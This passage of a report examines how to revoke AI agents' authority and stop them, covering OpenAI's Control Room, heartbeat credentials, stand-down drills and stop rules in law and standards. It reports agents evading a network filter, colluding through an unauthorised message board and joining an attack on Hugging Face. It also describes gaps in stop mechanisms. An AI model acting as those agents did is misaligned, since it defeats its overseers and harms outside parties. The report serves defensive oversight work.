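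The VERA researchers also recorded 500 runs of workflows they had built in the agent framework LangGraph. In 320 withdrawals, a shared agent still had another source of authority. Their method kept the agent running in all 320, whereas cancelling everything below the arrow always stopped it. Cleaning up only local records missed at least one affected agent in all 880 withdrawals that should have reached another organisation. The researchers chose workflows that share agents, so these figures show how each method handles such cases, not how often they arise.

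The formula assumes that one source of authority is enough. If company rules require both departments to approve a courier, a withdrawal by either one should stop the agent, and T gives the wrong answer. VERA also does not cover delivery. It determines which agents should lose authority, but something like the C4 and C5 checks must still confirm that they have lost it.

VERA lets the courier agent keep working for returns but doesn't settle what happens to a van it is already booking for complaints. Zhu and Wang would end that job unless returns has its own grounds for approving exactly the same booking and somebody formally moves the job to that approval. Without this rule, the agent could finish the order that the complaints department withdrew, because it is still allowed to work for returns.

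### Credentials that need a heartbeat

A company can let every copy of a permission expire instead of tracking each one down. In 2026, Saurabh Deochake proposed heartbeat-bound credentials for groups of AI agents. Each credential is a lease that heartbeats renew, so when the manager stops the heartbeats, even agents that nobody listed lose their access.

The cost is a period during which the old permission still works. In *VERA*, Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting for it as

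outdated actions = v × (L + δ)

where v is the number of actions per second, L the lifetime of the credential or cached answer, and δ the delay in passing on the revocation. At two refunds a second, a lifetime of 30 seconds and a delay of five, 70 refunds can go out after the manager's decision.

Zhu and Wang accept heartbeats as one useful piece of evidence, provided that every use of a credential depends on them. The queued van booking shows the weakness of heartbeats, because the worker no longer needs the credential by the time it expires.

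In the C0 to C5 study, Liu and colleagues also simulated ten ways of revoking access at 1,000 gateways when revocations fail to reach a fifth of them. Their version of the heartbeat scheme failed because it needed 12 messages per gateway, against a limit of 8.1, and left no record that a revocation had taken place. The requirement for a record is hard to meet for a scheme that ends access by ceasing to send messages. These failures are weak evidence of how quickly the scheme would end an agent's access.

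Only two of the ten methods met every requirement. In the first, the issuer sent revocations directly to the gateways, which then sent each other any that were missing, and 0.9 outdated calls per gateway got through. In the second, gateways checked a shared log every ten seconds, which let through about 51 outdated calls per gateway but took six messages instead of eight. When revocations failed to reach half the gateways, the repairs pushed the direct method over the message limit, while the log method stayed within it. Asking a central service about every call took 600 messages per gateway, which is why companies cache the answers.

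### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a service that can stop any job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers. It reduces the problem of many gateways by placing the check in the inference engine, the program that runs the model, which every such job has to pass through.

ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) describes the procedure. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code registers with Control Room, specifies an approved safety case (a written argument that the work is acceptably safe) and receives an identifier. The code attaches this identifier to every request for model output, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, the engine rejects the request.

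One identifier covers every model and engine that a job uses. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, OpenAI kept this check out of the experiments' code because many teams write that code and often change it. Far fewer paths lead to the models, and the company manages those paths centrally, so a badly written experiment can't disable the check that stops it.

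The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI as saying that a job can keep receiving model output for at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives a stop instruction. The delay comes from caching, which OpenAI says it needs to handle the number of requests. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that the company is trying to reduce the delay to zero. OpenAI could have the engines check whether each request is still allowed, but that requires a very fast service. It could also send each stop directly to the engines, but then it would need to confirm that every engine had received it, and should probably keep a short cache lifetime as a fallback.

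If Control Room goes down, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to research on frontier models at the time of the announcement and would extend to other research within days. Halting all of this work during an outage is easier to accept in a laboratory than in a hospital or a moving car, because a paused experiment can usually continue later.

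Control Room stops only the model's output. The job's own code keeps running, according to ETV Bharat. If the model's last output was an instruction to delete some files, that code can still delete them. A program that the agent has already started on another computer can also keep running without further output from the model. In Liu and colleagues' terms, Control Room can provide C4 for the engines, but establishing C5 would require checking the files, accounts and outside websites that the agent could reach.

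A job could also get output from a model the system doesn't control. According to Diario TI, OpenAI continuously searches for models that staff run outside the system, but it can't refuse requests to another company's chatbot. Control Room also doesn't cover the models that serve OpenAI's customers, though Raj reports that the company has other ways to take those down. The service also has to catch automatic restarts that register the same experiment as a new job, because otherwise stopping one identifier achieves little.

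All the performance figures come from OpenAI. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the company has published no independent measurements and hasn't disclosed how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have stopped a job.

### Thirty-five seconds after the decision

The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the instruction. Before that, someone or something has to notice the problem and decide to act. An incident from September 2026 shows how long this can take.

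An agent in training at OpenAI got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Diario TI gives the timeline, based on OpenAI's report. A monitor, a second model that reviews the agent's actions, raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member began investigating three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and people were unsure whether to stop it. Someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

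The whole episode lasted up to 165 minutes. An agent that takes one step every ten seconds would take 990 steps in that time but only three or four in 35 seconds, so reducing Control Room's delay to zero would barely have changed the outcome.

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If this rule applied to the September run, the run should have ended about two hours earlier. Even when everyone follows the rule, a 15-minute detection time and a 30-minute review leave an agent running for 45 minutes, or 270 steps at the same pace.

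If a problem is serious enough, the monitoring system can now send a stop order straight to Control Room without waiting for review, though this causes more false stops. For a training run, that is probably acceptable, because engineers can save its state and resume it after a false alarm, but they can't take back anything the agent sends to an outside website while they are discussing the alert.

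## How is a stop tested, and what do the rules require?

In September 2026, an agent was already in contact with an outside chatbot when OpenAI found out that an automatic stop didn't work. Many stop functions can fail without anyone noticing until they are needed, because people seldom use them. A driver notices broken steering at the next bend, but a dead emergency brake receiver can go unnoticed for months.

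### What a yearly test finds

Engineers start with a target for the probability of failure. For a safety function needed no more than about once a year, the safety integrity levels (SILs) limit the average probability that it fails when needed. SIL 2 allows between 0.1% and 1%, and SIL 3 between 0.01% and 0.1%. To meet the target, technicians carry out proof tests, which are regular checks meant to find faults that nothing else would reveal.

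Say that a hidden fault disables the vehicle's brake receiver once in a million hours on average, and that a technician tests the receiver every year, or every 8,760 hours. The fault can appear at any time between two tests, so on average it lasts half a year before the technician finds it. The share of time without a working stop is about

U = λ · T / 2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044

where λ is the fault rate and T the time between tests. That is 0.44%, within the SIL 2 range. In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, four or five have no working stop at any given moment, and nobody knows which. Monthly tests would reduce the figure to 0.04%.

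The formula assumes that the test finds every fault. A technician who presses the button while the vehicle is parked can hear the brake valve switch, but doesn't learn whether the brakes hold at speed. If such a test misses one fault in ten, the missed faults remain until the company scraps the vehicle. Over a ten-year life they add 0.44%, which brings the total to 0.83%. Testing monthly instead of yearly lowers the total only to 0.47%, which is still slightly worse than one complete test a year.

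Tests can also cause the kind of fault they are meant to find. A technician may disconnect the brakes for a test and forget to reconnect them, much as staff at the petrochemical plant left the key in the "program" position. If this happens after one test in 500 and is discovered only at the next test, it adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance that the stop will fail when needed, however often the tests take place.

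### Breaking the link on purpose

A proof test usually takes place on a good day, with a working link and a correct clock. To see how the stop behaves on a bad day, engineers use fault injection, which means causing the failures deliberately. Here are some tests for the delivery vehicle, which drives at 10 m/s with a 2 s lease:

| Injected fault | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Cut the link while the vehicle is driving | The vehicle comes to rest within 30 m |
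| Delay every message by 3 s | The same, because each heartbeat has expired when it arrives |
| Order a stop, then replay a recorded "go" | The vehicle stays at rest |
| Restart the receiver after a stop, then replay the "go" | The vehicle stays at rest |
| Restart the receiver while the vehicle is driving | The brake controller's own timer stops the vehicle within 30 m |

A vehicle that mistakenly counts its lease from the arrival of each heartbeat passes the first test, which cuts the link, but keeps driving in the second, which delays every message by three seconds. The fourth test combines two faults because a restart can erase the vehicle's message counter.

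Tests can also miss failures that depend on timing. Suppose a receiver takes five seconds to restart and loses any stop order that arrives during one twentieth of a second within that time. A stop sent at a random moment in the restart will be lost once in 100 tries on average, and 300 tries would have about a 5% chance of missing the fault. Engineers can automate such tests on a bench, but the tests find only the kinds of failure that somebody thought of. No test of one robotaxi would have shown what happens when a hundred of them stop at once in Wuhan.

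The tester has to measure the result where the effect occurs. For the vehicle, one camera can film the operator's button and the wheels together, which avoids comparing two clocks. The control panel might show "stopped" after 0.25 s, when the vehicle has accepted the order but will travel another 10 m. For the complaints agent, the tester can check the record of a test account at the bank, much as Liu and colleagues counted files and database rows.

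### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" for AI agents. The organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that the agent can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything. An agent should get no access until it passes.

The proposal requires testing agents as a team because of an incident in July 2026. During an internal security test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Drills with one agent at a time could not have shown what the agents would do together.

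In his column *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Gleb Tsipursky suggests a drill for internet providers. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a queued message to a supplier and a queued account update, then withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then checks, without relying on the dashboard, whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all. The credentials should also have an expiry time, and the test should take place before then, so that expiry can't be mistaken for a successful revocation.

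This is a much better test than pressing a button and watching a light turn green, but neither proposal says how many drills are enough. A stop that fails one time in ten will still pass 30 drills in a row about 4% of the time. It is practical to run software drills thousands of times, but the organisation should repeat them after each change to the model or its tools. Some drills should also use an agent instructed to keep going, because an agent that stops when told to leaves the gateways untested.

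A drill also needs a time limit. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion piece on defence systems, proposes that people should be able to stop unauthorised actions "within the time the mission requires", with independent records to confirm it. The article includes a response time from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose test agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July. That delay did no known harm in a laboratory, but an agent that pays two refunds a second would make 7,200 payments in an hour.

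### Rules for machines and weapons

Machine builders have had detailed rules on stopping for decades. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, requires the stop function to work at all times and to meet a minimum reliability of SIL 1 or a comparable level on another scale. That level allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, which is ten times the rate for the receiver in the example above.

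IEC 62745, a separate standard for wireless controls, requires the machine to stop automatically when valid signals no longer arrive. It also addresses the risk, absent with wired buttons, that a worker might grab a handset that is switched off or paired with another machine. Both standards require designers to prevent confusion between active and inactive stop buttons, for example with a button that lights up only while it works.

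The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which replaces a 2006 directive, will require manufacturers to protect safety software and data against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must keep evidence of any intervention in that software. Losing a network connection must not create a hazard or prevent a stop that someone has already ordered.

For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation allows a remote supervisor only to start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive, which comes close to requiring a lease. The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself, so a lost connection should end the work without disabling the brakes.

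Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon is on an unmanned vehicle and loses contact with its operator, it must not select new targets itself. But the directive doesn't treat lost contact as revoking the selection of earlier targets, so an operator who selects a target, loses the link and then notices civilians may be unable to prevent the attack.

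Another provision requires the weapon to complete its attack within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or ask the operator before continuing. A short period limits how long the weapon can keep acting on a withdrawn order, provided the commander chose the period with a lost link in mind.

### The AI proposals of 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may resume.

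The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would fill part of this gap. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off users, suspend accounts and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. Such incidents include a loss of control, interference with a lawful shutdown order, and unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

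The bill requires evidence beyond the company's acknowledgement. Once the company confirms that it has carried out an order, the department has to verify this through an audit, system data, an inspection or another forensic review. The bill doesn't require anyone to look for effects that continue elsewhere.

The bill's definition of an incident may leave out attacks that begin in a test, because it covers only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. That attack began during a test, but the agents had left the test environment by the time they reached Hugging Face, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the emergency power would have applied.

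U.S. House records list the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. Its main sponsor, the Democrat Ted Lieu, said two weeks later that it had to pass this year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers had not agreed on any federal framework for AI, and Perez wrote in October that Congress had still not enacted a stop regime. The bill lapses if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. IT Brew mentions a Senate bill, announced in September, with an "emergency button".

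The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary advice in 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence". It recommends mechanisms to block, contain or terminate agents, and drills for using them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that organisations should have shutdown policies for cases where their monitoring fails or someone tampers with it. Before restarting agents, they should check that the shutdown mechanisms work, which amounts to a proof test.

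Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guide leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guide does tell organisations to coordinate with affected parties and accept reports from them, but it is voluntary, so an outside company whose systems an agent has entered can't insist on either.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice in August, with formal guidance to follow. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, says the advice calls for isolated environments, oversight and tight access controls. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and should make it easy for others to trace an agent's activity back to them. According to an opinion piece in Gulf News, the advice also says that ending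 the agent's own processes may not be enough, so emergency controls may also have to restrict its network access and cut its connection to the computers running the model.

### Which rules set a time limit?

| Rule | Version or start date | Time limit for the stop |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13850 | 2015 edition | No general figure; it depends on the machine's risks |
| IEC 62745 | 2017 edition | A time-out after the last valid signal |
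| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | A time-out for remotely controlled mobile machines |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | None |
| Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 edition | The attack has to end within the intended period |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | None for the shutdown; the company confirms it "as soon as practicable" |
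| Guide by NIST, NSA and CISA | October 2026, voluntary | "Rapidly" |
| NCSC advice | August 2026, interim | "Immediately" |

An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

A tester can check a time-out with a stopwatch, even if the manufacturer chose its length, but has no way to measure "rapidly". The AI Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident and 48 hours to ask for reconsideration of an order, and it gives the department five days to answer. Fines for violating the emergency provisions can reach $20 million a day. The Act sets no time limit for the shutdown itself, though the department's later rules might.

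AI regulators could borrow the approach used for machines. Each company would declare the longest time between a stop order and the last possible effect, and show in drills that its system stops within that time. OpenAI has published a figure of 35 seconds for Control Room, though it covers only the model's output. A single legal limit for all systems would be harder to justify, since a second is a long time for a trading agent and an hour may be acceptable for one that summarises reports.

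### Who may press the button, and what would break?

IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should be able to stop an AI agent built into business software. The bill settles this only for the government and the largest AI companies. For everyone else, Gulf News reasonably advises deciding before an incident who may stop an agent and who may approve a restart. Either the vendor or the customer could be allowed to stop the agent, but both would have to agree to restart it.

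Under the bill, a company must obey a government order even while contesting it. If the department doesn't answer the company's challenge in time, the challenge fails. The company can then go to a federal appeals court. Requiring companies to obey first makes sense in an emergency, but a mistaken order could keep a service offline for at least a week.

Something similar has already happened without the bill. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an AI company, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A news report he cites says it had 90 minutes. One of the models, Fable 5, didn't return worldwide until 1 July. The stop worked, but it affected far more people than the order required because the company had no narrower control.

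As more services depend on AI, such a shutdown could disrupt hospitals or power grids. To allow for a graduated response, the bill would require the department to consider milder measures when writing the rules, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The department would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. Operators also need drills to check that the backup works. The Eurasia Review article proposes that defence programmes demonstrate that their staff can continue essential work without the AI.

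Other critics doubt that a universal switch is possible. In IT Brew, Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, compares it to shutting down the internet globally. He recommends that organisations control their own agents and keep other people's out. Jim Sherlock, another security executive quoted there, recommends credentials that expire. These local measures are achievable now, but they can't stop a copy of a model that somebody else is running.

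A more ambitious design puts the lease in the hardware. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that work only with a valid licence. Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank says engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated tampering. Countries with access to such chips would also have to agree to put the mechanism in all of the most advanced ones, and any chips sold without it would keep running.

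Daniel Popovski of the Governance Institute of Australia argues that a "big red button" mentality undermines accountability, and that organisations should prevent agents from misbehaving in the first place. Prevention deserves more effort than a stop button, but an organisation can't rely on it alone when its agents look for gaps. The Hugging Face attack began in a test environment that was supposed to keep the agents in.

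A harder objection is that a way to stop agents doesn't help people decide when to use it. Ariel Parnes, whose company Mitiga also sells security services, made this point in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, when the security company CrowdStrike launched a product for terminating them. He said the difficult part is knowing which agent to stop in time. In OpenAI's September run, people hesitated for more than two hours after the alert, which supports his view.

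Perez's data suggest that the means of stopping a system is often missing too. He found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents of AI harm. Where a stop would have been possible, incidents involving agents or physical harm mostly lacked the technical means, while those involving economic or informational harm usually lacked the authority to act. Two language models classified the incidents, so the exact shares are uncertain. A drill that begins with an unexplained alert, instead of an order to stop, would test both the decision to stop and the means of doing so.
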